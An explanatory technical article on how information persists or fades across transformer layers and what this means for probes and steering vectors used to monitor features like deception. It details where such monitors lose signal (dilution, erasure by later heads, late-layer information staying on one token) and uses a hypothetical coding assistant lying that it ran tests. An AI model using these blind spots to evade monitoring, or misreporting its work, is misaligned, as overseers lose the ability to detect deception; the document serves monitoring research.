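# How far information persists across transformer layers, and how this limits the monitoring of safety-relevant features

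## Background: the residual stream, probes and steering vectors

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). For every token, the model keeps a single vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

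Safety-relevant features, such as deception, a hidden goal, or a model's awareness that the stakes are high, do not always show in the text the model produces. To detect them, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that take the residual stream at some layer as input. A probe that flags behaviour in a running model serves as a monitor. Researchers also steer models by adding a steering vector to the stream at a chosen layer to change what the model does. Both methods require choosing a layer, and the right choice depends on how many layers a feature persists for after the model computes it.

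### From embedding to prediction

The vector starts as the token's embedding, a row that the model looks up in a table. Its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Write h(l) for the vector after layer l, with h(0) for the embedding. Each layer then performs the update

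h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)).

The h(l) on the right is an unchanged copy of the stream before the layer, and f is the layer's computation. In most models, f consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each block adds its result to the stream as soon as that result is computed.

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current token's vector with the vectors of all tokens up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the head's output at token i as the sum of a(i,j) · x(j) · W over all tokens j up to i, where a(i,j) is the weight, x(j) the vector of token j, and W a learned matrix. This is a weighted average of transformed vectors. Theorists expect repeated averaging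 in very deep stacks to cause rank collapse, in which all token vectors in one input converge.

The MLP multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a non-linear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. It does this for every token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens.

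A monitor that reads a token's vector can find information about that token and earlier ones, but not later ones. Attention at each layer uses the other tokens' vectors as they were on entering that layer, so if the model computes something at layer 30 on one token, later tokens can receive it only from layer 31 onwards. That information can reach lower layers only through the text, when the model outputs a token and then takes it as input.

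Normalisation is the remaining ingredient. It rescales a vector to a standard size, so that the numbers entering a block stay within a manageable range. The form now dominant in language models, according to *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that this placement gives large expected gradients near the output layer at the start of training, which makes high learning rates unstable, and that the gradients behave well if normalisation moves inside the blocks. That arrangement, pre-normalisation, is the standard today, as Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization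 Placement for LLMs*, note. With N for the normalisation, a full layer reads

a = h(l) + Attention(N(h(l)))

h(l+1) = a + MLP(N(a)).

Each block takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, while the stream itself stays unnormalised. A feature's strength in that input therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream, not on its absolute size. When the stream grows with depth, a feature that stays the same size makes up a smaller share of what later blocks receive. After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector, and a matrix called the unembedding converts it into a score for every possible next token.

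The update implies that h(l) is the embedding plus the outputs of every block so far. Elhage and colleagues conclude that information stays in the subspace where it was added until a later layer actively deletes it. They also point out that the stream is crowded. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have contributed to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

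In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt warns against making too much of the additive form. If a vector v is added to the stream at one layer, the stream at a later layer is not simply its original value plus v, because every block in between receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly. The copy in the update equation always keeps an early contribution as one of the summands, but the other summands may obscure it, and later blocks may not respond to it in proportion.

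### Reading a feature with a probe

A linear probe takes the vector h at one layer and computes

score = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their entries, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as a detection. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed such classifiers as a way to study intermediate layers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The model's own weights stay fixed throughout, and only w and b come from training on labelled examples, say vectors from honest and from deceptive answers.

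Logistic regression is a common way to find w and b. It converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means method takes less computation. It sets w to the average vector of the deceptive examples minus the average vector of the honest ones.

Difference-of-means and logistic regression can find different directions, even in two dimensions. Suppose the first entry of h is 1 for deceptive answers and 0 for honest ones, plus random noise from the topic of the conversation. The second entry contains only that same noise. The class means differ only in the first entry, so the difference-of-means probe uses only that entry, and its scores are noisy. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly.

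That flexibility makes overfitting easy. With 4,000 dimensions and 500 examples, some w will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test on fresh examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends another safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and report how much better a probe trained on the real labels does.

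### Scoring a probe: AUROC

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines it as how often a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC requires no threshold and doesn't depend on how common positives are.

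If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, one number determines the AUROC. That number is d', the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. The argument is short, and *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) sets it out. Subtract a random negative score from a random positive one. With a standard deviation of 1 in each class, the difference is again normal, with mean d' and variance 2, and the AUROC is the probability that it exceeds zero:

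AUROC = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The difference-of-means probe in the two-dimensional example has d' = 1 if the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, so its AUROC is 0.76.

But a monitor in use needs a threshold, and it can perform poorly at that threshold despite a high AUROC. Under the same assumptions, a threshold with false-alarm rate p catches a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d') of the positives. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives this formula.

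| d' | AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, that rate produces about 100 false alarms for every deceptive conversation.

The formula also shows what kind of change between layers hurts a probe. Doubling the whole stream doubles the gap between the class means and the spread around them, so d' stays put. If later layers add unrelated variation along w until the spread has doubled, and the means stay where they were, d' halves. A fall from 4 to 2 looks mild in AUROC, from 0.998 to 0.92, but at 1% false alarms the monitor goes from catching nearly everything to missing most of it. (A retrained probe might recover some of the loss by using other dimensions to subtract the new variation.)

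### Changing a feature with a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to the residual stream during a forward pass:

h(l) → h(l) + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. The model's weights don't change, and the remaining layers process the altered vector as they would any other. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues built an early steering vector by taking the difference between two prompts' activations at one layer. One prompt expressed a property such as love, and the other expressed its opposite.

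It is now more common to average over many examples, which gives the same difference-of-means direction that can act as a probe. Barez and colleagues note that the weights of a trained probe can also serve as v, but a direction that detects a feature well may not steer it well. In the two-dimensional example, the best probe subtracts the second entry from the first. Adding its weights to the stream would also lower the second entry, which has nothing to do with deception.

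### Which layer, and what it means for a feature to persist

Each probe or steering vector is specific to a particular layer. Researchers usually try many layers, and often several token positions, and keep what works best. A plot of performance against layer number is called a layer profile. To compare models of different sizes, one can use the depth fraction, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. For example, layer 20 of 40 has a depth fraction of 0.5.

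Detection may fail at both ends of such a profile. Suppose a coding assistant hasn't run the tests it was supposed to run, and is about to answer "yes" when the user asks whether it did. At layer 0, the vector of the last token before the answer contains only that token's embedding, perhaps that of a colon. Attention has to bring in the question and the record of the work, and some layer has to register that they don't match, before a probe could use this vector to distinguish a lie from an honest reply. After the last layer, only the unembedding uses the vector. It needs the information that the next word is "yes", which is the same whether the answer is true or false. The architecture doesn't require information about the lie to remain in the vector at that point, though nothing removes it automatically.

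A feature can "persist" in several senses, and a restaurant example can illustrate the differences. A waiter learns that a guest is allergic to nuts and notes it on the order slip. The manager walks past and glances only at the allergy box on every slip. The cook makes the dish.

Suppose the waiter notes a guest's nut allergy in the margin of the order slip, using a private shorthand. The manager glances at the slip and misses the note, but the cook knows the shorthand and leaves out the nuts. Now suppose the waiter writes the allergy plainly in the box, but the cook has already finished the dish from a shouted order. The manager can easily read the allergy, but rewriting the slip would not change what the guest eats. If soup washes the ink away, nobody can learn about the allergy from the slip.

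Information is recoverable at a layer if the activations there determine it in principle, however hard it is to extract. It is linearly readable if a linear probe can extract it, and causally effective if changing it at that layer changes the model's output.

A successful linear probe shows that information is recoverable, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues say that it may be "leftover" information from earlier processing. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Steering can change the output by adding a feature that was absent, so successful steering at a layer doesn't prove that the feature was there beforehand. Removing a feature without effect doesn't prove that the model ignored it, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

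A feature can seem absent from the early layers even though the information is already there. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's vectors, so anything recoverable from all the tokens' vectors at layer 20 was already recoverable from those at layer 10, if only by running the ten layers in between. When deception seems to appear at layer 15, the model has put that information into a form a probe can read, or has moved it to the token the probe is applied to.

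## What signal propagation theory says is lost with depth

If the first thirty layers of a network turned every input into nearly the same vector, a probe at layer 30 could barely distinguish the inputs. Later layers would have the same problem, and training could hardly get started. Researchers developed signal propagation theory, the study of how the size and similarity of activations change from layer to layer, to understand this training failure. Its early results concern the similarity between two inputs to the same network, while its results for transformers mostly concern the similarity between two tokens of the same input, which affects monitoring differently.

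### Similarity between two inputs

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied fully connected networks with no attention or skip connections. In a transformer, skip connections add each layer's input, unchanged, to its output. Each layer in the networks they studied multiplies the previous vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a non-linear function φ. They drew the weights at random, as one does before training, with variance σ_w²/N for layers of N neurons. The constants were also random, with variance σ_b².

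In a wide layer, every entry is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries roughly follow a normal distribution, and averages over them become predictable. This is the mean-field approach. It describes a pair of inputs by the average squared entry q of each vector and the correlation c between the two vectors. With φ = tanh, q often settles to a fixed value q* within 4 layers. After that, the correlation follows a simple rule, the correlation map:

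c(l+1) = (σ_w² · E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²) / q*

Here u and v are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c(l), and E stands for the average over them. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point of the map. The fate of nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point,

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(u)²],

where φ′ is the derivative of φ. One can read χ as the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference between two inputs. If χ is below 1, small differences shrink and all inputs converge to the same vector (the ordered phase). If χ is above 1, small differences grow, and every pair of inputs drifts towards the same correlation c* below 1 (the chaotic phase). Correlations typically take about 20 layers to get close to the fixed point.

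The chaotic phase is no better for a probe than the ordered phase. Inputs stay distinct, but near-duplicates end up as far apart as unrelated inputs, so a probe trained on one input can't be expected to work on its near-duplicate.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out the speed of convergence. Close to the fixed point the map is almost a straight line, so in the ordered phase each layer multiplies the gap 1 − c by χ. After l layers the gap has shrunk by χ^l, which equals e^(−l/ξ) with

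ξ = −1/ln χ.

This depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the gap falls to 37% of its starting size. For χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and the gap falls to 3% after 32 layers and 0.004% after 96. For χ = 0.99, ξ is about 100 layers, and it grows without limit as χ approaches 1, the "edge of chaos". Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on two datasets of small images and found that training worked only if the depth was not much larger than ξ.

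ξ is better understood as a measure of how long a difference between two inputs stays easy to use than as the depth at which information disappears. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) argues that the signal propagation literature never defines the "signal" it claims to track, and that a high correlation between two inputs doesn't mean that either has lost its signal. For recoverability, this objection seems right. Two vectors with a correlation of 0.99996 are still different, and a probe can make up for a smaller difference with larger weights. Information is lost when the difference falls below the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic, or below unrelated variation along the same direction.

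Skip connections greatly slow the decay. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, added them to random fully connected networks and found that, for tanh and several related activation functions, the correlation approaches its fixed point at a polynomial rate instead of an exponential one. If the gap to the fixed point shrinks as 1/l, about 1% of it remains after 96 layers, roughly 250 times what remains under exponential decay with χ = 0.9. An infinitely deep random network with skip connections still loses the original arrangement of its inputs, but at practical depths the correlation stays well away from either extreme.

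### Tokens in a network of pure attention

Attention can also make vectors similar, because it replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over many tokens. If all the token vectors of an input become equal, the matrix with those vectors as its rows has rank one, which is why this is called rank collapse.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analysed networks that consist of attention alone, with no skip connections and no MLPs. They subtracted from every token the single vector that fits all tokens best, and tracked the size r of what remained. Applied to one layer, their bound reads

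r(l+1) ≤ k · r(l)³,

where k grows with the size of the weights and the number of heads. With k = 1 and a starting value of 0.5, three layers give 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so if the shared part of the vectors has a size around 1, the computer would round the differences away after the third layer.

The cube comes from how attention turns scores for pairs of tokens into weights. When token 1 attends to token 5, one part of the score depends only on how token 1 deviates from the shared vector. This part shifts all of token 1's scores equally, so it cancels when the model turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Another part depends only on how token 5 deviates. It doesn't cancel, but it is the same for every attending token, so it can't make their attention patterns differ. Differences between attention patterns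 therefore come from products of two deviations, which are of order r². The unequal weights then act on token vectors that differ by order r, which gives r³. As tokens become more alike, their attention patterns do too, and the next layer merges them faster.

The bound guarantees collapse only if r starts out small enough. With k = 1 and a starting value of 2, it allows r to grow to 8 and then 512. But Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range in experiments. In the three transformer models they tested, the attention layers on their own made the token representations converge quickly, both before and after training. MLPs can slow the process by stretching differences, which enters the bound as a larger k. Layer normalisation doesn't help, since rescaling vectors cannot create new directions.

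Deep transformers can avoid collapse even without skip connections. In *Deep Transformers Without Shortcuts*, He, Martens and colleagues (2023) changed how attention is initialised to limit how similar tokens become, and trained deep transformers with neither skip connections nor normalisation. These models needed about five times as many training steps to match standard transformers.

### Do skip connections prevent rank collapse?

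With skip connections, one route through the network bypasses every attention layer and carries the original tokens to the end. Dong and colleagues use this route to prove that infinitely many settings of the weights keep r at or above its starting value at any depth. Their example is a network in which every attention layer adds zero. Collapse is therefore avoidable, but the proof doesn't show how a typical network behaves.

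In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) studied the typical case by drawing the weights at random. They multiplied each block's output by a factor α before adding it to the residual stream. To keep the mathematics tractable, they assumed that every token attends equally to all tokens, replaced the MLP's non-linear function with a linear one and left out normalisation. If α stays fixed, the average correlation between tokens approaches 1 as the number of layers L goes to infinity. If α instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√L (residual scaling), the correlation approaches a value below 1 that still depends on the input.

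Collapse can arrive early. For n tokens that start out at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, Noci and colleagues' formulas simplify to an average correlation of

(g − 1) / (g − 1 + n), with g = (1 + α²)^L.

With 100 tokens and α = 1, the predicted correlation is 0.07 after 3 layers, 0.39 after 6 and 0.98 after 12. With α = 1/√L, it stays below 0.02 at any depth.

A more recent theorem appears to support the opposite conclusion. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves a "residual rank obstruction" for attention with skip connections and no MLP. If the token matrix has less than full rank, then for almost every such input the next layer strictly increases the rank. Taken literally, the theorem rules out very little, because matrices below full rank are already a vanishing fraction of all matrices. The proof makes more sense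 as a claim about almost every matrix of a given rank. Inputs whose tokens are all exactly equal are among the exceptions, because every average over them is equal too, so no later attention layer can separate them.

These results are compatible because one concerns rank and the other concerns correlation. Take two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.000001). Their directions differ, so the matrix has rank two and Cirrincione would count no collapse. But their correlation is 1 to twelve decimal places, so Noci and colleagues would count an almost complete collapse. At any finite depth, skip connections leave some difference between the tokens, and the correlation reaches 1 only in the infinite limit. Skip connections therefore prevent collapse if it means an exact loss of rank, or if the weights are suitably chosen, but they are not enough to prevent the correlation from approaching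 1 in a typical random network without residual scaling. Correlation is the more relevant measure for a monitor, because a probe has to find a difference among other variation, and a rank of two does not guarantee that the difference is large enough to find.

### A toy example

Suppose each layer of a transformer with skip connections adds α times the mean of all token vectors to every token. Each token's vector is the sum of that mean and the token's own deviation from it. The skip connections carry the deviations forward unchanged, because each layer adds the same vector to every token, while the mean grows by a factor of 1 + α per layer. After L layers, the deviations have the same absolute size but have shrunk by a factor of (1 + α)^L relative to the mean.

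Over 32 layers, the shrinkage is about 21-fold for α = 0.1 but 2.7-fold for α = 1/32. Making α proportional to 1/L keeps the shrinkage bounded at any depth, since (1 + 1/L)^L never exceeds 2.72.

Noci and colleagues need α to shrink only as 1/√L, which allows much larger additions, because their weights are random. A random matrix turns the mean in a random direction before the layer adds it, and in thousands of dimensions that direction is almost at right angles to the existing vector. By Pythagoras, the squared length then grows by a factor of 1 + α² per layer, so α² must shrink as 1/L. The table compares the cases for two tokens that start with a correlation of 0.

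| What each of 32 layers adds | α | Growth of the shared part | Final correlation of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean itself | 0.1 | 21 | 0.996 |
| The mean itself | 1/32 | 2.7 | 0.76 |
| The mean itself | 1/√32 | 183 | 0.9999 |
| The mean, turned in a random direction | 1/√32 | 1.6 | 0.46 |

The last two rows use the same α. If training makes the layers add to the shared part in a consistent direction, a scaling that works for random weights could be far too weak. The theory can't determine where trained models fall between these two extremes.

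He and colleagues note that standard transformers typically add each block's output without explicitly scaling it. Pre-normalisation partly replaces that scaling. Because every block receives a normalised copy of the stream, its output stays roughly the same size while the stream grows, so each addition is smaller relative to the stream than the one before. If the shared part starts at length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, its length after 32 layers is 33. If each layer instead added a copy of the whole shared part (α = 1), the length would double at each layer and exceed four billion.

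The original arrangement, post-normalisation, removes this protection by normalising the stream itself after each addition. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) compares the two arrangements in an idealised model in which tokens move continuously through the layers. With pre-normalisation, the token vectors turn towards each other more slowly as they grow longer, whereas with post-normalisation they keep turning quickly. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that post-normalised networks start training close to collapse. But *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) finds that pre-normalisation only delays collapse, since idealised attention that runs long enough brings all tokens into a single cluster under every normalisation scheme.

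### When attention is too sharp

Both the toy example and Noci and colleagues' theorem assume that every token attends equally to all others. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, dropped that assumption. They let a number β set the scale of the random weights that produce attention scores. A small β gives similar scores and nearly equal attention weights, and a large β gives widely spread scores. For very long inputs they found a sharp transition. If normalisation fixes the vectors' length and the average correlation between tokens is c, the critical value is

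β_c = √(2/(1 − c)).

Below β_c, attention is close to uniform, and a single attention layer without a skip connection makes all token vectors point in the same direction. Above β_c, each token attends to only a few others. This keeps the token vectors distinct, but the random initial weights determine which tokens receive attention, so the pattern is unrelated to meaning. Giorlandino and Goldt call this concentration of attention entropy collapse, where entropy measures how evenly a token spreads its attention. Models that start in this state train unstably or not at all.

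Sharp attention only delays rank collapse. The threshold β_c rises as the tokens become more alike, so a stack of layers can start above it and end below it. For example, if Giorlandino and Goldt's formula is applied repeatedly without skip connections, with β = 4 and a starting correlation of 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.67, 0.84 and 0.98 over three layers. By then β_c has passed 9, and the next layer completes the collapse.

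Skip connections can counteract rank collapse but not entropy collapse, so the workable region combines small β with strong skip connections. The skip strength a model needs depends on its depth. Giorlandino and Goldt mapped the workable region for a 60-layer model in the style of BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. They then trained 60-layer models from two starting points in each region, and the models that started in either kind of collapse failed to learn.

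In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first tokens of an input therefore average over very few tokens and remain distinct. Giorlandino and Goldt expect collapse only among tokens late in a long input. Monitors often read those tokens, such as the last one before the model answers.

### From random weights to trained models

Most of these theorems concern random weights, so they describe a network before training, which may undo the effects they predict or make them worse. Dong and colleagues' bound is an exception, since it holds for any weights of limited size, but it covers only networks without skip connections. *Force without transmission* (2026) also notes that rank-collapse theory describes initialisation. Its experiments had to weaken the skip connections of small transformers to produce collapse.

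The models that people want to monitor have also been selected for avoiding severe collapse at the start of training. Noci and colleagues proved that when all tokens have the same representation, the training signal for the weights that compute attention scores vanishes. A network that starts out badly collapsed therefore learns poorly, and nobody deploys it.

Some of the theory's predictions still hold after training. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, derived formulas for the size of activations in transformers with random weights, and found that they still held approximately in a 48-layer model after 100,000 training steps. But that result is about the size of activations, and similarity between tokens seems to behave differently after training.

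In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured similarity directly. They ran 96 long documents through 8 trained models with 28 to 48 layers, and through 156 untrained versions in which they had replaced the weights inside the layers with random ones. At each layer they computed document distinguishability and the effective number of directions in which the tokens of one document vary. Document distinguishability is how far a document's average vector lies from those of other documents, relative to how much the tokens vary within the document. Rank collapse would send it towards infinity, because the variation within a document would vanish.

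Most of the untrained networks drifted with depth, towards collapse when the random weights were small and towards noise when they were large, but none of the 8 trained models did. Their distinguishability rose quickly in the early layers, then slowly, settling around 1. In the later layers, the tokens of a document still varied in roughly 117 effective directions, far fewer than the thousands of dimensions available but far more than one. In Pythia-1.4B, whose developers published its intermediate training states, the change from the untrained to the trained pattern came early in training, between steps 256 and 512.

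The architecture does tend to lose information with depth, as the theory predicts, but training largely overcomes this tendency. Dong and colleagues' cubing result therefore doesn't imply that a monitor at layer 40 of a trained model has nothing left to read.

### What partial collapse would hide from a monitor

None of these works tested a monitor, so this is an inference from the theory. Rank collapse removes differences between the tokens of one input, but the vector the tokens come to share still depends on the input. A monitor needs differences between tokens to find which statement in a conversation was the lie, but the shared vector may be enough to decide whether the conversation as a whole is deceptive.

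As a toy example, suppose a conversation has ten statements with one token each, and a lie adds a vector v to its own token. The mean across tokens then contains v/10 whether the lie was the third statement or the seventh. If only the mean survives, we can still tell that someone lied, but not which statement was the lie.

Even the presence of a lie may be hard to detect from the mean. Suppose a probe reading the right token separates lies from honest statements with d′ = 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98. Now average over 100 tokens, only one of which carries the lie, and assume that the other variation is independent from token to token. The gap between the classes shrinks 100-fold, but the standard deviation shrinks only 10-fold, so d′ drops to 0.3 and the AUROC to 0.58. If a feature instead shifts all 100 tokens by the same amount, as a role the model plays throughout might, the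 gap stays the same while the standard deviation shrinks 10-fold, which raises d′ to 30. Real variation is rarely independent, since a topic affects every token at once, so the actual gain would be smaller. Averaging should still favour features of the whole context over features of a single moment.

Song and colleagues' measurements give this picture limited support. In the trained models, it became easier with depth to tell which document a token came from using only that token's vector. But document identity is a much broader property than deception, and most tokens in a document carry some trace of that document's identity.

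Trained attention also doesn't have to average evenly. A head can learn to give most of its weight to the one token that carries the lie and copy that information to later tokens, and then the 100-fold shrinkage doesn't apply. Whether a model does this presumably depends on whether the information helps it predict text. Under this theory, a monitor that has to locate a lie is safer reading the token where the lie occurs, at a layer soon after the model has computed the feature, than relying on a late token in a deep layer.

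## How later layers dilute or erase an earlier signal

Trained models largely avoid rank collapse, but later layers can still dilute or erase a feature that an earlier layer writes into the residual stream. They dilute it when they leave it unchanged while the stream keeps growing, so that it makes up a shrinking share of the total. A later layer erases the feature by writing the opposite vector, which cancels it. Unlike erasure, dilution leaves the signal in the stream and hurts a probe only under certain conditions.

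### How fast the stream grows

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm of a token's vector (its geometric length) grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost a fivefold increase in total. In many other open models from the following years, the norm also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers, although in a few of them it falls over some layers.

Some growth in the norm is hard to avoid. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple case in which every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. As in the earlier toy example with random directions, the squared lengths add, so the norm after L layers is about √L. The relative size of an early contribution then halves whenever the layer number quadruples, for example from layer 10 to 40 and again from 40 to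 160. Growth of 4.5% per layer shrinks it much faster in the long run, halving it every 16 layers.

For the residual stream's norm to keep growing exponentially, later layers must produce ever larger outputs. An output at right angles to the stream must have about 30% of the stream's norm to increase that norm by 4.5%. Each block's input is normalised, so the larger outputs can't come from a larger input. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow with depth at about the required rate.

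A model may learn this because deleting old content is difficult. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that each block receives a token's vector after normalisation, which removes information about the vector's norm. Suppose two tokens have vectors that point in the same direction, but one has a norm of 100 and contains a feature of size 5, while the other has a norm of 200 and contains the same feature at size 10. After normalisation the two inputs are identical, so the MLP writes the same vector for both. If it subtracts 7.5, it overshoots on the first token and leaves a quarter of the feature on the second. Adding new content large enough to drown out the feature doesn't require matching the feature's size exactly.

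### How far back later blocks reach

Hiding old contributions from a block tests whether it still uses them. In one such test, each block of GPT-2 XL receives only the sum of what the last k layers added, instead of the whole residual stream. The model's effective layer horizon is the smallest k that leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged. At the smallest values of k, the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) is close to 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss falls smoothly as k increases, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers.

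At 4.5% growth per layer, a contribution from 10 layers back retains 64% of its original relative size, and one from 25 layers back retains 33%. Contributions therefore seem to become dispensable at roughly the distance where dilution has made them small. But part of the improvement at larger k occurs because fewer layers are affected. With k = 25, the first 25 of the 48 layers still receive everything. Old contributions may also become dispensable, even if they are still strong, because the layers in between have already used them.

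### What dilution does to a probe

Suppose a probe detects a feature with d' = 2 at the layer that writes it. Later layers leave the feature unchanged, but unrelated variation along the probe's direction grows 4.5% per layer, as fast as the residual stream's norm. The gap between the class means stays the same, while the spread around them doubles about every 16 layers.

| Layers after the feature was written | Relative size | d' | AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
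|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 16 | 50% | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 32 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |

These numbers depend entirely on the assumption about variation along the probe's direction, which can fail even when the norm grows. For example, doubling the whole stream leaves d' unchanged, and a probe that standardises its input, by subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation, wouldn't need new weights.

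The norm also grows if later layers add the same large vector to every input. This shifts all scores equally, and the constant b in the probe's formula absorbs the shift. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) makes a similar point about the very large entries in some token vectors, which can dominate the norm but add little variance because they stay roughly constant across inputs.

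Variation at right angles to the probe's direction also doesn't affect the probe's output. Suppose the class means differ by 2 along the first axis, with a standard deviation of 1, and later layers add noise with a standard deviation of 10 along the second axis. The activation norm rises sharply, but a probe that reads only the first axis still has d' = 2.

The table therefore describes a stream in which new variation spreads evenly over all directions. A probe does better than the table suggests if the additions are mostly constant or lie in other directions, and worse if later layers reuse its direction for something else. Measuring the norm can't distinguish these cases, so one has to measure the spread of the probe's scores at each layer or retrain the probe there.

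A probe trained on the normalised stream needs larger weights to detect a diluted feature, and the usual penalty on large weights makes such a feature harder to learn. Standardising each entry of the input partly corrects this.

### When a later layer cancels the signal

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes erasure in a four-layer model. One attention head in layer 0 writes a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction, together removing 90.7% of the first head's output. When the experimenters kept this output out of the information that the six heads copy, the opposing writes fell to almost nothing, so the heads were reacting to that particular output.

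If the output had carried a feature with d' = 2, and the noise came from elsewhere, the remaining 9.3% would give d' = 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.55. At 4.5% growth per layer, dilution would take about 54 layers to weaken the signal as much. A monitor in such a model would have to read the feature in the short interval before the six heads act. But the information may survive in another form, because the layer in between can use it first.

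Standard transformers have no separate delete operation, so to erase an earlier signal, a layer has to learn to write a vector that cancels it. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an experimental design with a scratchpad stream. Before writing to this stream, each layer can remove whatever lies along a learned direction. If a safety-relevant feature lay along that direction, a single layer could remove it from the scratchpad.

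Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for signs of erasure in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. On ten random maths word problems, they computed the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it is added to. This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It was then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, which they interpreted as erasure. Around the middle it turned positive, as if later layers were strengthening what was already there.

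A negative cosine means that a layer writes against the stream's overall direction, but it doesn't identify which features shrink, so we can't conclude from it that the first half deletes safety-relevant features. If all token vectors share a large component, a layer that only reduces this component has a negative cosine but leaves every difference between honest and deceptive inputs intact. A layer could also delete one small feature and add several others with hardly any effect on the cosine. Csordás and colleagues warn that this measure can mislead when a layer erases and writes at once, or when features share directions.

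### Why late layers change less

In the same model, the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream stays fairly steady through the first half and drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rises again only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later outputs much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the model's prediction about as much. Late layers seem to adjust the next-word prediction largely independently of each other.

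They also skipped layers only on earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the stack had hardly any effect, except for some layers at the very top. What the model computes late in the stack on one token therefore mostly stays on that token. If the model detects a lie at layer 60 while processing the lie, that information may never reach a monitor on the last token of the conversation. A feature from the first half is more likely to reach later tokens. The measurements take the maximum effect over small samples, so they would tend to reveal rare uses of late layers, but only on the kinds of problem included. Qwen 3 32B partly departs from this pattern. It uses all its layers, and it appears to collect information from earlier tokens mainly from around layer 40 onwards.

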